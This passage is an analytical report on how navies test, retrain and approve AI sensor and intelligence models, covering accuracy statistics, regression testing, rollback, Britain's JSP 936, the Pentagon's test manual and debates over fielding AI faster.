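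In October the company announced a contract to put a working detector, the Intelligent Perception System, on five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. The system uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, follow and classify vessels, and warns the bridge when one is on a dangerous course, according to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026). It also creates digital records of passing ships, which sailors now log by hand on paper. Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026) gives the contract's value as $25 million, citing Breaking Defense, and notes that the ships' names and the installation date are not public. The DECK prototype collected thousands of hours of data, but neither the Navy nor the company appears to have published detection or false alarm rates for either system.

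The sonar tool, SensorMAX, helps helicopter crews find submarines. At the Rim of the Pacific exercise, two MH-60R helicopters dropped sonobuoys, which are buoys with underwater microphones. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes SensorMAX, says a crew could monitor eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before. When a new sound appeared, operators at a ground station labelled it, retrained the model and sent a small update to the helicopters over an encrypted link.

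The company says the exercise "proves" that the system finds submarines faster and more effectively than traditional methods. The only published measurement comes from an earlier trial against a standard training target. A Lockheed engineer told Fabey, in *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, that SensorMAX had cut seven and a half minutes from the initial detection, when the company had expected about five. He did not say how long detection used to take, so the saving could be a tenth of the time or most of it. False alarms matter too, because lowering a detector's threshold can make it faster while producing more of them.

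Fox was more forthcoming about another pilot project, a language model that helps sailors maintain a ship's radar. It saved the sailors time but had not yet made the repairs much better or kept the radar working longer.

### Why both freezing and retraining are risky

A fixed model performs worse as conditions change. A submarine's sound varies with ocean conditions, the submarine's state and the sensor's performance, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed demonstrates AI-enabled sonar classifier updates during RIMPAC*. Salt builds up on camera lenses, and an opponent who knows about the cameras can change a ship's lights or outline.

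The Navy's models for detecting underwater mines became unreliable after deployment as conditions changed, according to Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*. The company says its software, which it sells, cut the time needed to retrain them from 12 months to two weeks. Those figures measure only speed, but a year is too long to depend on an unreliable model.

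Retraining adjusts many of a model's internal numbers at once, so a model that learns a new sound may get worse at recognising an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Test results for the old version are then only a rough guide to the new one, and nobody can calculate how much of that evidence still applies without testing again. By comparison, the threshold refresh in the Istanbul study changed one number and did not alter the network.

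If a navy never updates its recognition model, the model will fit its waters less and less well. Weekly updates may keep the fit very good, but the navy will have little evidence of that, whereas it has good evidence about a model it leaves unchanged.

### What a sound update involves

When a careful team retrains a model, it labels new examples, holds some data back, tests the new model on old cases, runs it alongside the old one, gets approval and keeps a way to undo the change. People ashore can do much of this. The ship's crew has to supply the first labels, host the trial and switch back if something goes wrong, but it has few specialists and a data link that Fox calls "a soda straw that can turn off in an instant".

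Labelling is easy in an exercise, because the navy knows where its own submarine was. On a real patrol an operator has to decide what made a sound. Suppose that 1 in 20 unfamiliar sounds comes from a submarine, and that operators label 90% of both kinds correctly. The share of "submarine" labels that are right is then

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

Two-thirds of the new training examples would be whales, trawlers or something else, and an over-the-air update would spread the mistake to every aircraft that received it. A second listener or another sensor could confirm each label first, but that takes much longer than five minutes.

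If a ship sends ashore only the clips in which its current model found something, the people who retrain the model never see the vessels it missed. The remedy is to send some randomly chosen clips as well, but this uses bandwidth. At one megabit per second, a terabyte of video would take about three months to send, and even a 1% sample would take 22 hours. Crews could instead store the sample and hand it over in port.

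The team must keep some of the labelled data out of training, as the NSA's researchers did with each courier in turn. It should divide the data by encounter or by voyage, because two pictures of the same ship taken a second apart are nearly identical. The Navy also needs a test set that its supplier, Applied Intuition, has never seen. The company provides the destroyers' cameras, the model and the updates, and it announced in May that it would also build the platform for a Pentagon programme to integrate, test and field autonomous systems (Applied Intuition, 2026).

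A regression test checks whether the new model still handles cases that the old one got right. A better overall score can hide new mistakes, such as more missed fishing boats at dusk. Testing each condition separately would reveal them, but it also produces false warnings. If a harmless update has a 5% chance of failing any given test, it will fail at least one of ten independent tests about 40% of the time. The team therefore has to decide beforehand which failures will block an update and which will only prompt a second test.

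Next, the new model runs alongside the old one on the ship. The crew sees only the old model's output, and the software records every disagreement. With 200 contacts a day and disagreement on 3% of them, somebody would have to review six cases, which might take half an hour. That may be manageable on a destroyer, but less so for a lone intelligence specialist. Running both models also requires more computing power, and Fox says that most of the Navy's ships are based on 1980s designs, with little spare space, cooling or electricity. The comparison cannot reveal vessels that both models miss.

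Someone with authority must then accept the new version, under official rules covered in the next section. A five-minute cycle leaves no time for anyone outside the mission to review each update, so a commander could instead approve limits in advance. For example, the commander might let operators add a new sound but not change how the model classifies familiar ones. The software would have to check that each update stayed within those limits.

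Rollback means returning to the previous version of a model. A ship needs a complete copy of that version on board, because the crew may discover a fault when the ship has no link. The software should also reject incomplete updates. Rollback doesn't correct records the faulty model has already made. If the model has logged wrong vessel types for two weeks, those records will have gone into the fleet's picture of normal traffic. Analysts can find and remove them only if every record includes the version of the model that made it.

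Different ships may also end up with different versions of a model, especially if some have been out of contact. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’* quotes an official named Haase, whose team needs target recognition that works in any environment. Haase expects to need "a fleet of models" and registries to track which one to use where.

### How many trials are enough?

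Suppose a detector makes an error in a share p of all trials, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Bounding the error rate at 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without an error, as in the earlier example of the Marines' news summaries. The result applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If the team wants the same assurance for each of ten combinations of sea and light, such as rough water at dusk, it needs about 3,000 trials. If it spreads 300 trials evenly, each combination gets 30, and 30 trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

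Even a very good model can easily fail such a test. The table shows how many trials a team needs if it allows a few errors, and how often two models with true error rates below 1% would pass.

| Errors allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
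| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A model with a true error rate of 0.1% would get through all ten conditions without an error only about 5% of the time. If the team allowed up to two errors in each condition, the model would pass 77% of the time, but the test would take 6,280 trials.

Those trials take time to collect. If each of the five destroyers met 20 suitable vessels a day, they would have 3,000 encounters in a month. But if only 2% of the encounters took place in fog, collecting 300 foggy ones would take 150 days. A navy that updated its model every month would have replaced it several times by then.

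Stored recordings solve part of this problem, because a computer can quickly replay 3,000 old encounters to every new version of a model. DECK could be as valuable for building such a library as for collecting training data. However, a library contains only the conditions that ships have already met. It also becomes a less informative test with repeated use, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes gradually fit it to those particular recordings. The library therefore needs a steady supply of new encounters.

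### Why video frames are not separate trials

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 300 frames of a passing ship in ten seconds. The ship, the light, the angle and the salt on the lens hardly change in that time, so a detector that finds the ship in the first frame will probably find it in the rest. Finding it in all 300 frames therefore doesn't give the team its 300 clean trials.

Statisticians estimate the number of independent trials that such data are worth with the formula

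effective trials = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames in each encounter, and ρ measures how alike the results within an encounter are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With one encounter of 300 frames and ρ = 0.9, the result is 1.1. Ten such encounters give 3,000 frames but are worth only about 11 trials. A clean record in 11 trials is compatible with an error rate of about 24%.

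The same applies to sound. Eight sonobuoys' recordings of one submarine are not independent trials, and neither are successive minutes of its engine noise. It is better to count encounters and define success by what matters to the crew, such as detecting a vessel before it comes within two miles. Encounters are still not fully independent if the ship repeatedly meets the same ferry.

Counting frames can also inflate accuracy directly. If a detector follows a large tanker correctly for ten minutes and misses a small boat that is in view for ten seconds, it is right in 98% of the frames but has found only one of the two vessels.

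### Accuracy figures that flatter a model

In statistics, p-hacking usually means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. In *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, Janssens and Middeldorp (2026) call it probability hacking and broaden the term to cover anything that makes a model's accuracy figure untrustworthy, intentionally or not. They illustrate it with two invented cases of radar software that detects small drones.

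In the first case, a start-up wins a public contract with a drone-detection system that had the best test results in both towns and open country. The start-up doesn't mention that all its training and test data come from fixed-wing drones. Attackers then fly a drone with rotors over a crowded event, and the system fails to detect it. Nobody has lied, and the accuracy figure is correct for fixed-wing drones.

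The second case involves deliberate manipulation. A military buyer demands 85% accuracy. The manufacturer trains its model only on data from clear, dry weather, and an employee adjusts the data until the model meets the target. The company refuses to reveal its methods because they are trade secrets. During a hailstorm the system triggers too early. The commander acts at once, has no time to reload, and loses the base.

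A fixed target such as 85% can be easy to reach without making a model better. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 40% of the time in hail. Its score depends on the test set:

| Share of hail in the test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 10% | 89.5% |
| 30% | 78.5% |

The model passes the first two tests and fails the third. A manufacturer can also get a pass by testing repeatedly. A model whose true accuracy is 80% has a 13% chance of scoring at least 85% on 100 random images. If the manufacturer draws ten such test sets and reports only the best result, the chance rises to 75%. Accuracy can be even more misleading when targets are rare. If 10 of 1,000 sound recordings contain a submarine, a program that never reports one is 99% accurate.

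Janssens and Middeldorp propose that suppliers register their research design in advance, including later updates. A supplier would have to state which data it will use, where they come from, what errors they may contain and how it will measure success. In the first case, the buyer would have seen that the data included no drones with rotors. Registration also suits frequent updates, because a supplier can set the tests for every later version in one plan.

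Registering a procedure would do less to stop a dishonest employee, who could register one and follow another. A buyer with its own secret test set would often notice that the model scored much lower than promised, so Janssens and Middeldorp seem too pessimistic in considering p-hacking very hard or impossible to discover afterwards. Neither registration nor a secret test set helps with conditions that nobody thought to include.

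### What a ship's officer needs when the link fails

Babick, a retired naval officer who now works for the AI company EdgeRunner, says a destroyer's second-in-command should demand AI that runs on the ship's own computers and shows the data behind its conclusions. It must not disrupt the ship's networks, and it should measurably reduce the crew's workload. When it fails, it must do so "loudly enough that watch standers notice before the gap becomes a hazard".

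The vessel detector on the destroyers comes with its own computers, so it can probably run without a link. But without a link the crew cannot receive new versions, and a ship that stays silent in wartime may keep an old model just when conditions are changing fastest. The screen could show the age of the model and whether anyone has tested it in the present weather. Lockheed Martin advertises SensorMAX as able to retrain on the device, without a data centre. That would remove the need for a link, but the crew would have to do all the checking.

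Babick worries just as much about crews becoming unable to work without the tool. Before accepting a tool, he wants an officer to ask what manual procedure exists if it fails, whether the crew has trained to work without it, and whether the software now holds knowledge that the crew used to have. He compares the danger with that of satellite navigation, which weakened sailors' ability to navigate by the stars within a generation. Officers could test for this by switching the detector off during an exercise and comparing how many vessels their lookouts miss with how many are missed by lookouts who never had it.

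Babick wants watchstanders to question the AI's output, but Janssens and Middeldorp argue in the drone-radar study that a commander cannot review it in real time and must be able to trust it "blindly". How well a crew can catch errors depends partly on the sensor. A sailor can check a camera detection through binoculars, but may have no quick way to check a faint sound that the software has picked out of the noise. Sonar models therefore need more evidence that they are reliable than camera models do before they go to sea.

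### The case for updating sooner

Waiting for complete evidence also has risks. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a "lifecycle paradox" in which armed forces buy hardware to use for decades but need to change its software within days and AI models within hours. It cites the war in Ukraine, where the ability to revise software quickly could influence the outcome of fighting within months. Fox goes further and attributes Ukraine's survival largely to its rapid adaptation.

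This is good evidence for cutting a 12-month cycle to two weeks, but much weaker evidence on whether a five-minute cycle is better than a daily one. Brown and Fox also compare DECK with the data collection behind driverless cars, but a warship may encounter very few hostile submarines, whose crews try not to be heard, whereas cars encounter other cars constantly.

A rough calculation can show when a hasty update is worth the risk. Suppose a submarine starts making an unfamiliar sound, which the current model detects 30% of the time. An update should raise this to 80%, but there is a 10% chance that the update is faulty. A faulty update would detect only 10% of submarines making the new sound, and would lower the detection rate for those making familiar sounds from 90% to 40%.

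| | Current model | Hasty update, on average |
|---|---|---|
| New sound | 30% | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73% |
| Familiar sounds | 90% | 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85% |

The update raises detection of the new sound by 43 percentage points and lowers detection of the familiar ones by 5. It finds more submarines overall if more than about one in ten makes the new sound. This is a strong argument for updating quickly when an opponent has changed its behaviour, but a weak one when an update is only expected to improve the score slightly.

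The calculation leaves out false alarms, which do little harm if the helicopter crew only drops another sonobuoy but could kill a friendly submarine's crew if the helicopter fires a torpedo. The helicopter crew could also run both versions and investigate an alert from either. With the same numbers, it would detect at least 75% of submarines with the new sound and 90% of the others, but it would get more false alarms and need twice the computing.

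## British and American rules for testing and approving military AI

Official rules determine who must accept a retrained sonar or camera model before a crew can rely on it, and what evidence that person needs. Britain's rules explicitly cover intelligence software. The Pentagon's test manual covers most of it but leaves out language models. Since January 2026, American leaders have treated testing as one of the obstacles to fielding AI quickly. Neither country's rules set a maximum error rate.

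### Britain's Joint Service Publication 936

The main British text is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. Its first part, a directive, dates from November 2024, and the ministry describes it as the principal policy framework for adopting AI. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026, but no new version appears to have come out. The second part contains the toolkit for rating a project's ethical risk. According to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for teams that develop AI for the ministry, it is not available to the public, so outsiders cannot check how a project gets its rating.

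Each major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its AI projects have proper assurance. All had done so by 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Each organisation's board must also send the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, an annual statement backed by auditable evidence.

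The level of approval depends on a risk rating that combines how bad a failure would be with how likely it is.

| Ethical risk | Who approves the project |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project |

The rating uses residual risk, which is the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. This can make a tool look safer than it is. Suppose a model labels 1 in 100 merchant ships as warships, and the project assumes analysts will catch 95% of these mistakes. The residual error rate is then 1 in 2,000. If tired analysts catch only half, the true rate is 1 in 200, but the project keeps its lower risk rating, and perhaps a more junior approver, until somebody measures how many mistakes the analysts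 actually catch.

JSP 936 requires a project to define the conditions in which its model is meant to work, such as the sensor, the sea area and the weather. The project must also analyse what could go wrong, record where the data came from, and list the model's known errors and weaknesses. Developers must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and an independent team uses the verification data to check the model. The tests must include unusual cases and show that the model behaves safely outside its intended conditions. JSP 936 sets no sample size or pass mark. The evidence must be proportionate to how much users will rely on the system, and the person who owns the risk judges whether it is.

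After an update, testers must check both new and existing behaviour to catch problems such as catastrophic forgetting. A five-minute retraining cycle like the one in the American sonar trial could meet this requirement only with automated tests. If a system in service behaves outside its acceptable limits, staff must withdraw it until somebody "at the appropriate level" has reviewed it. The directive does not specify which officer orders the withdrawal.

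Some of the safeguards that matter most for intelligence are only recommendations in JSP 936, which uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice. Projects *should* identify other sources that an operator can compare with an AI's advice, and an expert *should* check any output that supports an important or risky decision. Older systems *should* comply as far as possible. The ministry calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist when it came out.

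Cockburn and Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026) is devoted to the problems of putting the directive into practice. Speed is a priority in Britain too. In June 2026 the defence secretary and other leaders wrote to all staff about the importance of adopting AI faster than Britain's adversaries (UK Ministry of Defence, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, 2026). CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that recent reforms have made British procurement faster but have not dealt with what is different about AI. It recommends developing a market of trusted assurance firms and building up the ministry's expertise as a customer.

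### The Pentagon's test manual

The closest American equivalent is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024. It covers operational testing, in which typical users try a system under realistic conditions. The Pentagon does not appear to have withdrawn it. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports the earlier tests done during development.

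The manual's best safeguard is a set of test data that the developers never see. It must contain no examples from the development data, and it must include unfamiliar conditions. Such a test would probably have revealed that the Air Force's missile detector was overconfident. It also makes it harder for a supplier to adjust a model until it passes.

As well as the model, testers must examine whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time. Survivability tests must include deliberate attacks, such as tampering with the training data or disguising an object to fool the model.

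A programme manager runs the project and makes sure that testers get the developer's data and models. Each programme's test strategy must include a data card and a model card, short documents that describe the data's origins and the model's intended uses, limits and measured performance. The armed services' own operational test agencies carry out the tests and report the results. An official called the milestone decision authority then decides whether the programme moves to its next stage.

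Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which sits above the services, to give independent advice on whether weapons work. The office reviews and approves the test plans of programmes on its oversight list, under procedures in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). Programmes not on the list depend on their own service's checks.

### Fewer testers and more pressure for speed

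In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| | Before the order | June 2025 | January 2026 |
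|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Of these, posts for naval systems | 15 | 6 | 8 |

The office also cut its oversight list from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Even so, there were almost four programmes for each civilian post in January 2026, compared with three before. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. They thought more weapons would now reach the troops with undocumented faults. They also worried that the services might use the faster "middle tier" acquisition route to avoid some tests.

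The Pentagon also has few people overseeing responsible AI. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI that month, according to the GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. The services and agencies do most of the work of applying the principles, but three people can hardly check how well they do it.

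Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 makes speed the priority. In it, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate, and sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The board could not waive tests required by Congress, but it could apparently waive the manual's rules on hidden test data and model cards. It is not publicly known whether the board has waived any test of an AI system.

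The board belongs to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Under the test manual, the same official judges whether the developmental test plans of some major programmes are adequate. According to GAO, the Chief Digital and AI Office, which oversees responsible AI, has also reported to the under secretary since August 2025. The under secretary is therefore responsible for removing delays and for several of the checks that cause them.

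The strategy also requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A month may be enough to run thousands of stored test questions, but not to find out how a new model changes analysts' habits. The measures Hegseth ordered cover speed of deployment, usage, effect on the mission and "model objectivity", but not error rates.

The Navy's own strategy followed in July and took effect immediately, according to the Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). It repeats the Pentagon's judgement that slow adoption of AI is the greater risk, as The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports. It also calls for putting language models and agents on warships, where sailors would use them to build their own applications.

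The US Navy plans to create an AI War Council to approve in advance how the rules for deploying AI will change in wartime (DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026)). The council is due to be created by the end of December 2026, and the Navy does not appear to have announced that it exists. Approving changes in advance could work well if the council decided in peacetime which tests a ship may skip. Giving commanders general permission to skip tests would be dangerous, because a model is most likely to encounter unfamiliar conditions in wartime.

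### Do the rules reach software that only informs a decision?

The British and American texts only partly support the common worry that governments write their rules for weapons and so leave out software that only advises people, even when its advice leads to a strike.

The best-known American rule, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, does not cover an intelligence tool on an analyst's screen, because it applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense (2025) still listed it among its governing policies in a September 2025 guidebook. The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. If engineers build the tool's recognition model into a missile or an armed drone, the directive applies to the whole weapon, even when the model only points out possible targets to an operator.

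The test manual goes further by defining an AI-enabled system as any "data system, software, hardware, application, tool, or utility" that uses AI. It therefore covers an imagery model for analysts if the Pentagon acquires the model through its normal channels. One clause mentions algorithms "that enable autonomous decision-making", which a programme manager might take to exclude tools that only advise, but the definition includes them.

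JSP 936 is the clearest of the three. It covers software such as object recognition for intelligence and surveillance, and decision-support tools that develop courses of action. It excludes public search engines, predictive text and common office tools whose output carries little risk.

| Tool | JSP 936 | Test manual | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship-recognition model for analysts | Yes | Yes | No |
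| Language model that summarises intelligence | Yes, unless it is a low-risk office tool | No | No |
| The same recognition model inside a weapon | Yes, with special attention | Yes | Yes |

The larger American gap concerns language models, because the manual excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. Operational testers therefore have no procedures in the manual for the models that the Pentagon wants to replace within 30 days. The order making the Maven Smart System permanent promised rigorous testing, but the manual does not explain how to test Maven's language tools. Agencies can still judge a model's summaries by their standards for human analysis, which were not designed for testing software. The manual may also exclude applications that sailors build for themselves, both because they use generative AI and because nobody acquires them through a formal programme.

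Both countries' rules also do not cover target databases, which are not AI. The old entry that led to the strike on the school in Minab would not have needed a model card or hidden test data. A model that read the entry would be subject to the rules on data quality only if its developers or testers treated the database as part of the system.

### Accrediting imagery models

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency began a pilot in 2024 to fill part of the gap for intelligence tools. The pilot, called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence), assesses models against a common framework for performance and risk, much as an independent laboratory assesses other products. It could spare each command from repeating the same basic tests.

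The agency had accredited two models by May 2025 and does not appear to have published a newer count. It also does not appear to have published the models' scores, the pass mark or the test images, so it is unclear what accreditation shows about false alarms or performance in unfamiliar weather. It is not publicly known whether a model loses its accreditation when engineers retrain it.

### One ship-recognition model under both sets of rules

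Suppose the British and American navies buy the same model for labelling ships in satellite radar images. At first, analysts use it to decide where to look next. A year later, engineers connect it to a target list, so every ship it labels as an enemy warship appears as a proposed target. The table shows what the two texts require at each stage, assuming the American navy buys the model through a formal programme.

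| Stage | Evidence required | Who signs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, Britain | Ethical risk assessment, hazard analysis, legal advice | The approver that matches the risk rating | The same approver |
| Purchase, US | Test strategy with data and model cards | The central test office, if the programme is on its list; otherwise the service | The milestone decision authority |
| First use, Britain | Independent verification across the stated conditions | The risk owner; the fleet's Responsible AI Senior Officer accepts the risk | Either of them |
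| First use, US | Results on hidden data and from trials with users | The milestone decision authority, after the test agency reports | The same authority |
| Link to the target list, Britain | New review of human control; new risk assessment if the risk changes | A more senior approver, if the rating rises | That approver |
| Link to the target list, US | New tests, if the change meets the criteria in the programme's plan | Not named | Not named |
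| Update, Britain | Tests of old and new behaviour | The risk owner judges the evidence | The risk owner |
| Update, US | Regression tests set out in the test plan | Not named | Not named |
| Fault in service, Britain | Monitoring of performance and conditions | – | Staff must withdraw it; no officer named |
| Fault in service, US | Monitoring for drift; a way back to an earlier version | – | No officer named |

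The danger is greatest when the model is connected to the target list. Its test scores stay the same, but a false alarm that used to waste a satellite picture can now lead to an attack. The British rules deal with this better because they require staff to re-examine how people control the system when it is put to a new use. Using the model to request satellite pictures might count as a moderate risk that the navy can approve by itself. Using it for targeting involves the use of force, which receives special attention in JSP 936, and might need the Second Permanent Secretary's approval.

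This protection works only if somebody reports the change, and the engineers may see it as a minor link between two approved systems. In the United States, the programme manager decides in advance which changes will trigger new tests, and could easily write criteria that cover new sensors and new versions of the model but not new users of its output. A simple technical remedy in both countries would be to make the target list reject data from any model not approved for that purpose.

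The American rules are more specific about testing the model itself. British developers must also keep verification data separate, but JSP 936 is less explicit than the American rules that the supplier may never see it. A combined procedure would test the model on data hidden from the supplier, as in the American rules, and review it whenever its use changes, as in the British rules.

Either navy could still approve a poor model after it made no errors in a test on only 30 warships. Officials in both countries would have to decide whether that was enough evidence, and neither text includes a method for doing so.

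### Does testing cost lives or save them?

The case for faster approval is that if a new tool finds mines or missiles better than the old one, crews face avoidable danger for as long as it is in testing. Hegseth has said that the Pentagon now treats barriers such as test and evaluation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Part of this reasoning also appears in JSP 936, which lets a project argue that an AI is acceptable if it poses no more risk than the person or system it replaces.

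The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress that the campaign against Iran was proving the power of AI in war, and that "the question now is not whether it works" but how to extend it to over three million users. The campaign did show that the military could strike targets very quickly, but its first day also included the strike on the school. Supporting Stanley's claim would require a comparison of errors with and without the software, which the Pentagon has not published.

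Opponents of the cuts argue that weak testing leads to deaths. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth that shrinking the test office "will cost service members' lives and waste taxpayer dollars" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025)). Test staff gave GAO similar warnings. These are informed predictions, not measurements of harm. Some former officials disagreed, telling Defense One that the cuts might reduce the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety. Others said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the cuts could speed up fielding but put independent oversight at risk.

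Some testing could be made faster without being weakened. A report from the think tank CNAS (March 2025) recommends adapting safety rules for tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because a failed trial endangers fewer people when the vehicle is uncrewed. This would save time in testing drone boats but do little for targeting software, which can already be tested safely on recorded data and endangers people only in use. CNAS also notes that technical scores may not match performance in operations, so a quick automated test cannot replace trials with users.

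Whether to skip a test depends largely on how soon users would notice a fault. Suppose a new targeting tool has a 20% chance of being faulty, and a three-month test would reliably reveal whether it is. A good tool prevents one mistaken strike a month, while a faulty one causes four extra a month. On average, fielding the tool at once prevents 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 mistakes during the three months, but causes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 extra mistakes for every month that a fault goes unnoticed. The navy therefore gains by skipping the test only if users would notice a fault within three months.

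A camera model that misses ships in plain view would probably not stay in use for long, because lookouts would report the misses. Faults in intelligence software can be much harder to notice. The identification equipment on USS Gettysburg had been failing for weeks without the watch knowing, and the school in Minab stayed on the target list for about ten years.
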